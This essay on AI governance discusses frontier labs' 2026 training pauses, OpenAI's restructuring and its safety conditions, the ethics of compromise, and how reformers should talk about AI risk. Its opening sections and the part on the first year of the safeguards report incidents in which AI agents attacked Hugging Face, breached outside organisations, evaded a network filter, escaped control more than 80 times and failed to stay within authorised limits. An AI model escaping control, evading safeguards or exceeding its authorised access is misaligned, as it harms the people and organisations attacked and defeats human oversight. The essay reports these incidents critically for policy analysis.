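In February Karnofsky predicted that no frontier company would unilaterally pause or significantly slow its development because of a policy like Anthropic's. People often make the broader claim that no company will stop alone for any reason. Several partial pauses in the following months are relevant to both claims. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the August pauses. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) covers September, and The Straits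 Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* covers November.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What preceded the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models by trial and error; its largest planned training run of this kind | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
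| Anthropic, August | External cybersecurity tests and riskier training exercises | Several weeks | Its models' breaches of three organisations during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it is confident of further safeguards | An agent in training evaded a network filter |
| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | No incident, according to Amodei |

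The broader claim is false, because two leading competitors each stopped valuable work without a law or a promise from the other. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Karnofsky's narrower claim has held up better. Most of these pauses came after accidents, not because a company had crossed a threshold it had written down in advance. The closest exception came on 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its own safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). In that case doubt was enough to trigger a pause, as Anthropic had intended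 with its old pledge, but the pause was partial, and OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September.

The role of accidents fits Karnofsky's point about evidence. After the attack on Hugging Face, a company that stopped could point to something that had happened instead of an ambiguous laboratory trial. This is encouraging if early accidents are small, but a company that waits for an accident before it stops is relying on the first serious one being survivable. Amodei says the July attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he feared that a more capable swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months.

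Anthropic's November delay is therefore the most interesting case. Amodei says that no actual or suspected incident caused it, although the July attack was one of his two reasons for wanting a slower pace in general. The company used the time to protect its models' weights better and to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving over 100 more. Small-scale research continues, and the company will extend the delay if the improvements are not good enough by January.

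Outsiders cannot easily check this because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training begin. The best evidence is that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement could bring legal penalties. The post also gives reason to doubt that the delay did much harm to the company, which released new models on 9 November and listed its shares ten days later. Anthropic seems to have lost more through an earlier decision. Amodei has said that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up a large part of a lead of several months. That decision delayed a release rather than training, but if his estimate is right, it is the clearest case of a company accepting a substantial commercial loss alone.

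The company has also begun to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable, while asking Congress to require 60 to 90 days of everyone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this absurdly small. He supposes that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement took off. At 14 days each, the waits would add up to 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 under the proposed law. (The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime.)

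A company is not hypocritical just because it does less alone than it asks of everyone. If a long wait helps only when rivals wait too, a short one may be the right choice for now. But the company's reason has to justify the size of the gap. Amodei says the short wait is an experiment, which Anthropic may lengthen. He does not give as his reason that 15 days would let a rival overtake it. Anthropic gave up four months with Mythos, so it could probably wait more than two weeks.

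None of these pauses properly tests the second premise, that the least careful developers would set the pace if a careful company stopped, because the pauses lasted weeks and the premise concerns a much longer stop. They do weaken Karnofsky's expectation that a company that stopped alone would just look alarmist. Anthropic's shares rose by 7 or 8% on the morning it announced the delay, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day. By then, the heads of OpenAI and xAI had publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. A better test will come if Anthropic reaches January with its security work unfinished and a rival about to overtake it. Its evaluators could then tell the public whether training had started, if the company lets them see the records and publish their findings.

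## What may not be traded away in a compromise

Companies that refuse to slow down alone may agree to do so together, and legislators who reject a strict law may accept part of it. Both compromises require people to give up something they care about. If some things are wrong to give up no matter what is offered in return, a reformer should know which they are before she starts negotiating.

### What makes an agreement a compromise

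Suppose a legislator wants an AI law to require outside audits every year, and her colleague disagrees. If she reads the evidence and changes her mind, they reach a consensus, and neither has given anything up. If she still wants yearly audits but drops the demand for nothing in return because she lacks the votes, she has capitulated. If they settle on audits every third year, which she thinks is too few and he thinks is too many, they have compromised.

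When a company and an auditor compromise on a fee, they are bargaining over interests. Neither thinks morality requires the fee it proposed, and the side that does worse only loses money. But when a legislator compromises by agreeing to a law that she thinks protects people less than it should, she may have to justify that to them.

### Whether disagreement is a reason to give way

A reformer clearly has a reason to compromise if she would otherwise lose. In *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy* (2005), the philosopher Simon May conjectures that only pragmatic reasons like this one ever justify moral compromise in politics. He thinks it is enough for compromise to be "accepted as a necessity without its being revered as a virtue".

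Suppose she has the votes to pass yearly audits without her opponent's help, and doing so would provoke no backlash. On May's view, she then has no reason to offer him anything, however sincere he is.

Daniel Weinstock disagrees in *On the possibility of principled moral compromise* (2013). One of his reasons is that compromise shows respect for opponents who can judge the matter as well as we can, and acknowledges the limits of our own moral reasoning. This seems to fit AI, where well-informed people differ widely about the risk of catastrophe. But May has a good answer, which is that evidence against a view is a reason to correct it rather than compromise on it. If an opponent's disagreement is evidence that yearly audits are a mistake, a legislator who supports them should reconsider which law is best and vote for it.

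Another defence of principled compromise starts from voting. Andersen argues in *What does morality require when we disagree?* that people have a principled moral reason to accept democratic decisions they disagree with. That can be true only if other people's disagreement can change which political position is right, all things considered. If it can, it can also give someone a principled reason to compromise.

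This argument seems to show that people owe each other a fair procedure, but a legislator who has just won a fair vote has already followed one. She has more reason to make concessions if the vote was less fair, for instance if the people the policy would burden had no say in it. Kappel's *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise* takes the moderate position that disagreement gives the principled reasons for compromise more weight in deciding which policy is best overall, though other reasons can still outweigh them.

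Even if May is right, a compromise can be both pragmatic and principled. His pragmatic reasons are about the bad consequences of refusing, and avoiding bad consequences is often a moral aim. A senator who voted for SB 53 because it would protect whistleblowers acted on principle by any ordinary standard. May would deny only that her opponents' disagreement gave her a further reason to compromise. So anyone who calls a compromise unprincipled needs to point to something in it that its supporters should not have agreed to.

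### The agreement over OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise money. The nonprofit controlled this arm, and investors' profits were capped. Microsoft, for example, could receive at most 100 times its initial investment, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*.

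In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to run the business as a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider interests besides its shareholders', and to end the nonprofit's control over it. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California not to object. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. On 28 October the two officials let a revised plan go ahead on 20 conditions. Engadget's *OpenAI's new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions* describes the May reversal.

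The comparison below comes mainly from Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Its signatories include Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, and Nathan Calvin, whose organisation sponsored SB 1047.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Control over management | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints and can remove the company's directors; approval rights over safety decisions |
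| Duty to the mission | Ahead of profit | At best balanced against profit | Ahead of profit for safety and security only |
| Investors' profits | Capped | No caps | No caps |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, then worth $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the company grows enough |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not reserved | Not reserved |
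| Promise to stop competing with, and help, a careful rival close to AGI | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, but not in the company's certificate of incorporation |

The most important safety condition lets the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, and bars the committee's chair from sitting on the company's board.

Jennings had set out to put safety ahead of shareholders' interests, keep the nonprofit in control and get it a fair price. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that she hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. Bonta said the concessions ensured that OpenAI would use its charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritise safety and stay in California (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues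 Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025)).

Microsoft also had to consent, and it received a stake of about 27%. It was bargaining over its interests, whereas the attorneys general were making a moral compromise, at least if they thought the mission would have been safer under the old structure.

### Better than what?

Not For Private Gain concluded that the restructuring "plainly does not advance its charitable mission" but was a substantial improvement on the original proposal of December 2024. These judgements are consistent because they use different baselines. The nonprofit came out much better than it would have under the December 2024 plan, but it lost the general control of the business and the profits above the caps that it had under its existing structure.

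Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* argues that the older structure is the right baseline. On its reading, the law allowed the restructuring only if OpenAI could show that the new structure would advance the mission better than the status quo, and the attorneys general could block it. If so, they had no reason to credit OpenAI for retreating from its first demand, since almost any settlement looks good compared with an opponent's opening offer.

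But they could not keep the old structure just by refusing the conversion. OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt if it did not convert, it claimed that nonprofit control was driving investors away, and a refusal might have led to a long court case. The old structure had also been weaker in practice than on paper. Some members of the nonprofit's board tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, and members then quit or lost influence, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*.

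OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its profit caps, so suppose that everyone except the nonprofit could receive at most $1 trillion in total, and treat the company's value as profit to share out.

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's share with the caps | 26% of the company |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

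In this example, the nonprofit does better without the caps if OpenAI is moderately successful, but much worse if OpenAI comes to own a large part of the world economy, which is the case the caps existed for. Altman once said that OpenAI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that no single group of investors should have that. The right to extra shares offsets some of the loss, but it applies only if the share value grows at least tenfold within 15 years, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares it covers. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this right also gives the nonprofit a financial reason to prefer speed, which could affect the committee that decides whether to stop a release.

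Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, asked a court to undo the restructuring. His lawyer said that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" (Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025)). In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports testimony from two law professors who saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, which had created about $200 billion in value for the nonprofit. But the jury answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), so the verdict does not settle whether OpenAI misused a charity. Musk said he would appeal.

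### The first year of the safeguards

OpenAI met at least one of the conditions only about six weeks before the deadline. The agreement gave it a year to have a second nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board, and on 9 September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. The other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors serve on both boards, according to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card*. The nonprofit's power to appoint and remove the company's directors is therefore held mostly by those directors themselves.

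In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which was a much harder test of the safety conditions. The *Report Card* says that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, one of its safety groups, shortly before the attack. Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). On 16 November, Bonta sued both the company and the nonprofit, which was responsible under the agreement for keeping the company safe.

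In the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed protections from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that agents had escaped. He says OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)).

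No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). OpenAI has a point about the other companies, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations during tests.

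The case is better evidence about the agreement's information-sharing provisions than about its power to halt releases. Senior executives must meet the attorneys general at least quarterly to give them timely information about OpenAI's operations. Yet Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If he is right, a year of meetings had not given him a reliable view of what the company was doing. He also sued under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which California could have used against any AI company without such an agreement.

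It is harder to say whether the safety committee failed. It has authority over the development of models as well as their release, so it could have demanded safer tests. OpenAI did pause work several times after July, but management may have made those decisions. The best evidence now would be records of the committee's important decisions, written when it made them, which Not For Private Gain had asked the attorneys general to require in November 2025.

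### Agreements that nobody should make

Avishai Margalit, in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), argues that people should be willing to give up a good deal of justice for peace. But he rules out what he calls rotten compromises, which establish or maintain an inhuman regime, one of systematic cruelty and humiliation. One of his cases is the US Constitution, whose drafters accepted slavery to bring the southern states into the union.

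A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would object that refusing to compromise would have freed nobody if the southern states had then formed their own country and kept slavery for longer. This objection is serious because Margalit's ban could leave the victims of a cruel regime worse off in order to spare other people from signing an agreement with it. The best defence of the ban is that people under pressure are bad at predicting such outcomes. In 1787, the people who predicted that slavery would fade away were not the ones who would suffer if they were wrong. A nearly absolute rule may produce better results than judgement in such cases, although this defence is itself consequentialist.

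OpenAI's restructuring is not rotten in this sense, whatever else is wrong with it, but some international agreements on AI could be. Suppose a government uses AI to track and imprison a minority, and other countries want its help in preventing accidents with advanced models. They could exchange safety test results with it without supporting the persecution. But if they gave it surveillance software in return for its cooperation, they would help maintain the regime, and Margalit would tell them to refuse such a deal even if the safety benefits were large.

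### Taking part in something one thinks wrong

In a 1973 essay, Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who needs work and opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job. If he declines, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams objected that this treats George's deepest commitments as one more item in a calculation, to be dropped whenever other people's plans make that convenient. He thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that a person with integrity cannot always act as if it made no difference who does something.

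Someone who thinks no company should build advanced AI yet would face George's choice if OpenAI's nonprofit offered her a board seat. If she declined, the person who took it would probably push less hard for safety. A consequentialist would say that she should accept and that refusing would be self-indulgent, because the people at risk care about whether a dangerous model is released, not about her conscience. This argument is stronger here than in George's case, because a director can vote to stop a release, whereas George could only work slowly. But her integrity still matters. If she would stay on the board whatever the company did, her threat to resign would be empty, and she would lose some of the influence she joined to get. Integrity may give her a reason to decline the seat, but that isn't an argument against having the seat.

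Complicity concerns what a person contributes to someone else's wrong. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), consider aid workers in the camps that sheltered Rwandans after the genocide of 1994. Some of the perpetrators controlled the camps and diverted aid to rebuild their forces. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left, while other organisations stayed because refugees would have died without them. Lepora and Goodin argue that how bad complicity is depends partly on how serious the wrong is, how much the contribution matters, and whether the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Complicity always counts against an action, but the good the action does can outweigh it.

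By this test, the attorneys general contributed a lot, because the restructuring needed their consent, but they did not share the investors' purpose. If removing the caps wronged the public, the attorneys general were complicit, though perhaps justifiably. Not For Private Gain was much less involved, because its members campaigned for better terms without having to approve the result.

A consequentialist would ask only what difference each person made. That leads to the same conclusion as the complicity view for the attorneys general, but a different one for large votes. The Illinois House passed its audit law, SB 315, with no votes against. A member who privately thought the bill unjust changed nothing by voting for it, so a consequentialist would have little objection to her vote. On the complicity view, she still helped to enact an unjust law by her own standards, and the fact that it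 would have passed without her is no excuse. Legislators probably need a view like this, because otherwise each member of a large majority could deny responsibility for what they did together.

### Answering for the result

In a 1919 lecture, the sociologist Max Weber contrasted two ethics. A person who follows the ethic of conviction does what is right and leaves the results to God, or blames them on the world. One who follows the ethic of responsibility answers for the foreseeable results of her actions, including those that come about through other people's ordinary failings.

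An attorney general acting purely from conviction would have refused to let a charity give up its profit caps. If OpenAI had then lost its funding to a less careful rival, he would have blamed the investors. An official who follows the ethic of responsibility can accept the agreement, but he shares responsibility for what OpenAI does next. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI chose to test its models. Weber would ask how much of it Bonta could have foreseen. Bonta did not have the facts he accuses OpenAI of withholding, but a month after the agreement, Not For Private Gain warned him that part-time directors could not oversee the safety of such a company without their own staff.

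Weber did not want politicians to live by the ethic of responsibility alone. He admired the mature person who takes consequences seriously but at some point says, in Luther's words, "Here I stand, I can do no other." A consequentialist will ask how the politician decides when she has reached that point. If she decides by the consequences, the ethic of conviction has added nothing, and if she doesn't, she is choosing a result that she believes is worse. Weber gives no rule for making this decision, so his account is more useful for describing good politicians than for guiding them.

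Michael Walzer's 1973 essay on dirty hands argues that a politician can do wrong even when the choice is justified. In one of his examples, a politician who opposes torture orders the torture of a rebel leader to find out where bombs are hidden in a city. Walzer thinks the order may be right, but that the politician is still guilty and ought to feel so. If he felt no guilt, we would have reason not to trust him with later decisions.

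Consequentialists reply that nobody can be guilty of doing the right thing. On their view, the politician should regret the harm, and feeling guilty is useful because it makes officials look harder for alternatives, but the feeling is strictly a mistake. This view is simpler than Walzer's, but it leaves out the person who was tortured. That person has a complaint against the politician in particular, and telling him that the torture did more good than harm does not answer it.

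In ordinary governance, these views differ in a small but practical way. Even if the October agreement was the best anyone could get, on Walzer's view the attorneys general would still owe something to the people who lost the profits above the caps. They could first acknowledge the loss and later try to reduce it, for instance when OpenAI next needs their consent. Bonta's lawsuit does not really meet that obligation, because it concerns what OpenAI did afterwards.

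### Bargaining as a trustee

A legislator may vote for a weaker AI law in exchange for school funding. She represents both the people who lose from that trade and the people who gain from it, and they can vote her out if they dislike it.

A trustee has less freedom. A guardian may settle an injured child's lawsuit for less than the claim is worth if a trial would be risky, but only for the child's sake. He may not accept a smaller sum in return for a new road in his village. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and Jennings's office says that in OpenAI's case these are "all of humanity". So she may compromise, but she may not give up something that belongs to everyone in exchange for a benefit to Delaware.

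Most of the October conditions pass this test. OpenAI's pledge to stay in California may not, because the jobs and taxes go to Californians, who are about one in 200 of the people Bonta was bargaining for. He could argue that the pledge also keeps the company close to an official who is willing to sue it, which would be an acceptable reason for a trustee if it was his actual reason.

A trustee must also be able to show that the price was fair, because beneficiaries usually can't remove him. Few of OpenAI's beneficiaries can vote in either state. When the restructuring took effect, two of the facts they would need most were still secret: the size of the nonprofit's right to further shares and the contents of a 2024 document that sets out the safety committee's powers. A legislator would face criticism for making a deal on undisclosed terms, but the secrecy is a more serious problem with a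 trustee because it prevents beneficiaries from judging whether he did his job.

Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted something closer to an ordinary charity settlement, with OpenAI's charitable assets going to an independent nonprofit. The precedent was Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that moved its assets to a for-profit company in the 1990s and gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. A similar settlement for OpenAI would have removed the conflict of interest on the boards, and the new nonprofit could have spent its money as it liked, even on campaigning for stricter AI laws. But the nonprofit might have lost the power to halt a release. Money is a good substitute for control in health insurance but a much worse one when the mission is to prevent a disaster, so a trustee could reasonably prefer a weak veto to a larger endowment,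 provided the veto works.

### Risks to people outside the deal

Everyone who signs an agreement on AI safety also decides for people who have not signed it. Bonta writes in his complaint that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from companies' unsafe experiments. He alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. A patient whose records are in such a database had no part in the 2025 negotiations, and OpenAI, Microsoft and two American officials could not consent on her behalf.

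Nobody could govern under a rule that forbids exposing people to any risk without their agreement, because it would prohibit roads and power stations. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests a more workable rule, under which each person has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but others may override that right if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. For example, a pedestrian accepts some danger from other people's cars, and in return she gets ambulances, deliveries and the option to drive.

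Consequentialists do not require an agreement to benefit everyone it affects. Suppose, using invented risk figures, that an agreement between American companies and their government lowers every American's risk of dying in an AI disaster from 2% to 0.5%, but raises everyone else's from 2% to 2.05% because the companies move their riskiest tests abroad. With about 340 million Americans and 7.9 billion other people, the agreement prevents 5.1 million expected deaths in America and causes just under 4 million elsewhere. A consequentialist who could get no better terms would sign. On Hansson's view, the agreement wrongs the 7.9 billion people who bear extra risk and get nothing in return.

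Hansson's answer seems right here, mainly because the parties could probably have found better terms if someone at the negotiations had represented the rest of the world. The two views agree that a deal lowering everyone's risk is worth making without anyone else's consent, even if it lowers the risk by much less than a reformer wanted.

OpenAI's restructuring would be a deal of that kind if the safety committee made the company more careful than it would have been without the agreement. Otherwise, the people outside the deal gave up the profits above the caps and got little in return. The two attorneys general can still improve those outsiders' position by insisting that the committee have its own staff and publish the document that defines its powers, and by making OpenAI compensate anyone its agents harm. Bonta's suit asks for restitution and for OpenAI to surrender any profits from the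 alleged violations, but the civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Even if a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would total only $400,000.

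## What reformers should ask for in public

An advocate who supports a weak law still has to decide how to describe it. Suppose she wants a regulator that can stop dangerous releases, but the only bill that can pass just requires audits, like the Illinois law. She could tell legislators only that the bill is worth passing. She could add that it falls well short of what she thinks necessary. Or she could say that it will keep the public safe, which would be a lie because she doesn't believe it. Saying only that the bill is worth passing isn't a lie, but it may still mislead legislators who assume that anyone who wanted more would say so.

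### The case for asking openly

Legislators depend on advocates for information about dangers they cannot easily assess themselves. If an advocate describes a milder danger than the one she believes in, they will make a worse decision. She also risks her credibility, because if she calls a reporting rule adequate this year and warns of human extinction next year, they will wonder why she didn't mention that danger before.

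Another reason to ask openly is that public demands may change what politicians can safely support. In the 1990s Joseph Overton, who worked at a think tank in Michigan, observed that on any issue politicians can back only a limited range of policies without risking their seats. This range, now called the Overton window, depends mostly on what the public accepts. If Overton was right, a demand that nobody will vote for this year can still be useful, because it gets people used to an idea and shows those who privately agree that they are not alone.

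Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in the institute's 2025 *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that people should state their real concerns about AI. He thinks many people in AI policy are afraid of extinction but talk about more respectable concerns, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

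Soares also thinks that a mild bill seems inconsistent with a warning of extinction. He thinks that listeners wonder why the people behind SB 1047 would ask for annual reports if they believed that AI could kill everyone, and so look for another motive. Senator Ted Cruz spoke of regulation as a roadblock in the race with China, and J.D. Vance said it would protect big companies from new competitors. Soares takes these remarks as evidence that politicians had not understood what the bill was for.

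Soares's description undersells SB 1047, which would also have banned unreasonably dangerous releases. And someone can make a modest request despite being very afraid. A tenant who is terrified of fire may ask for a smoke alarm because the landlord has refused to install sprinklers. Her request looks suspicious only if she doesn't explain it. An advocate can likewise say that she thinks AI may kill us all, and that she supports a reporting law because it would help the government see the danger coming. So Soares has a good argument against hiding the gap between the danger and the remedy, but his argument against mild bills is much weaker.

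Reformers can ask for what they think is right without asking for the most drastic measure. In the discussion that followed the essay, one reader sympathised with people who put the chance of disaster nearer 25% than 90%. He said he could not honestly say that AI development should just stop, because some ways of stopping it would make things much worse. To be candid, he had to say which kind of stop he wanted. The same standard applies to opponents of regulation. A trade association that wants no AI law at all misleads Congress if it presents a light federal standard as what public safety requires.

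### What a strong demand can cost

Officials may stop inviting an advocate whose demands they find absurd, and allies may leave. Zoe Lofgren already thought SB 1047 paid too much attention to catastrophe and too little to discrimination, so a bill that mentioned extinction in its first line would have been very unlikely to win her support. Opponents can also attack the demand instead of the bill.

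Suppose a weak reform is worth 3 and a strong one 10, and that publicly demanding the strong one lowers the weak one's chance of passing from 50% to 40%. The expected loss is 0.3. The demand makes up for this if it raises the strong reform's chance by more than 3 percentage points. That is a small increase, but nobody can measure so small a change in a future law's chances, so people on each side can assume the figure that suits them.

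### The dispute over SB 1047

While friends of his were drafting SB 1047, Soares advised them to be much more explicit about extinction and to include enforceable rules. After the veto, one of the drafters decided this advice had been completely wrong. The drafter thought the bill was slightly too controversial and that diluting it a little more might have saved it. Soares thought the veto showed that the cautious message wasn't working.

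The veto fits both theories. Suppose that a bill like SB 1047 had a 60% chance of a veto under either theory, because it was too strong according to the drafter's and too timid according to Soares's. Then the veto should not change anyone's confidence in either theory. Soares accepts that the evidence did not distinguish between them. A proper test would require the same governor to consider a bolder bill and a milder one at the same time.

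Newsom did sign a milder bill, SB 53, a year later, which is some evidence for the drafter's view of what can pass. But SB 53 was far milder than SB 1047, not just slightly, Newsom by then had a report from his own experts to rely on, and nobody has tried the bolder bill.

Soares and the drafter may not disagree about what can pass. Soares later recalled telling the drafters that an explicit bill would be less likely to become law but would do more for the public debate, though he warned that this could be hindsight. A critic asked him who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stricter, since the companies and investors who lobbied against it surely would not have. That is a strong objection to the claim that boldness wins votes, but it doesn't address the claim about public debate.

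Soares thinks SB 1047 harmed public debate. He says it encouraged people to believe that annual safety reports could more or less solve the problem, and that anyone who mentioned extinction wouldn't be taken seriously. The critic thought the bill would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, and that officials have since become more receptive almost entirely because AI has become more capable. Later events don't settle the disagreement. Three states have passed frontier AI laws since the veto, so SB 1047 evidently didn't end the debate, but none of those laws bans dangerous releases.

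### Endorsements as evidence

Soares's best evidence that bluntness works is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they asked for an endorsement, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Nearly all the people they reached through slight personal connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, reacted well, and most endorsed the book. The drafter of SB 1047, who was advising Soares on which names would impress Washington, said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of the Overton window, but added that courage working in 2025 did not show it would have worked in 2023.

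MIRI's essay acknowledges how selective this evidence is. The authors gave up keeping a complete table of their attempts, but most of the elected officials and AI workers they approached declined to comment, and few of the celebrities they emailed replied. Nobody sent a milder book to a similar group, so a milder book might have done just as well. Endorsing a book is also much easier than supporting a treaty. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none had endorsed it publicly when Soares wrote. He can say that they are more supportive in private than in public, and that more candour from others would help them speak. A sceptic can answer that their public position is what affects votes.

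### Experiments with messages about AI risk

Bluntness doesn't seem to repel people who have chosen to listen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a talk and discussion about the book at Harvard in March 2026. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or something similarly severe rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The survey had no control group, the audience was already worried, and the results could not show whether the change lasted.

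How an advocate describes the danger also affects how concerned people become. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about AI risk. Every story raised concern, but stories about identifiable victims raised it more than stories about statistics did.

The strongest evidence against leading with extinction risk comes from a March 2026 trial by the research group Social Change Lab. The group randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. A tech founder new to AI safety reports the results in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.

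| Harm | Score for mobilising people |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The top score is exactly 100, so the index probably compares the messages with each other. If so, a score of 14 does not mean only 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. The researchers registered the trial in advance, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results.

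The founder also cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi on 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Stories about existential risk increased participants' concern about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms. So warnings of extinction do not seem to distract people from other problems, but they may be a poor way to collect signatures for a petition.

An advocate may not have to choose between these subjects. The consultancy Engagious tested messages on conservative and liberal focus groups in July and August 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence worked with both men and women in both political groups. It started with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then covered the attack on Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophe. Focus groups are weaker evidence than a randomised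 trial, but this result suggests that a speaker can begin with what listeners already care about and still state her main fear. If she always ran out of time before reaching that fear, she would again be hiding it.

These studies mostly vary the danger, while Soares and his critics also disagree about the remedy. A direct test would ask some voters to support a pause and others to support audits, and then measure what each group thought of a modest bill. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's June poll of 1,007 likely American voters, came a little closer. It found that voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. The institute campaigns on the issue, and respondents give up nothing by choosing an option in a poll. Even so, the result suggests that mandatory standards are already acceptable to most voters, and that politicians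 who treat them as daring are behind public opinion.

### Radical demands and radical tactics

Researchers call the more extreme wing of a movement its radical flank. A radical flank could help moderates by making them look reasonable, or harm them by making the whole movement look unreasonable. It may be radical in its demands, its tactics, or both. A group that marches peacefully for a permanent ban on advanced AI has a radical demand and moderate tactics, while one that blocks a road to win a reporting law has a moderate demand and radical tactics.

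Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, varied a group's agenda and tactics separately in online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about this group and then about a moderate group, whose description was always the same. In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either better farm conditions or an end to all use of animal products. It either held peaceful demonstrations or blocked traffic and threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks. In the climate experiment, it wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. It either marched or damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars.

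| First group's tactics and agenda | Support for moderate group, animal rights | Support for moderate group, climate |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate agenda | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate tactics, radical agenda | 5.12 | 70.2 |
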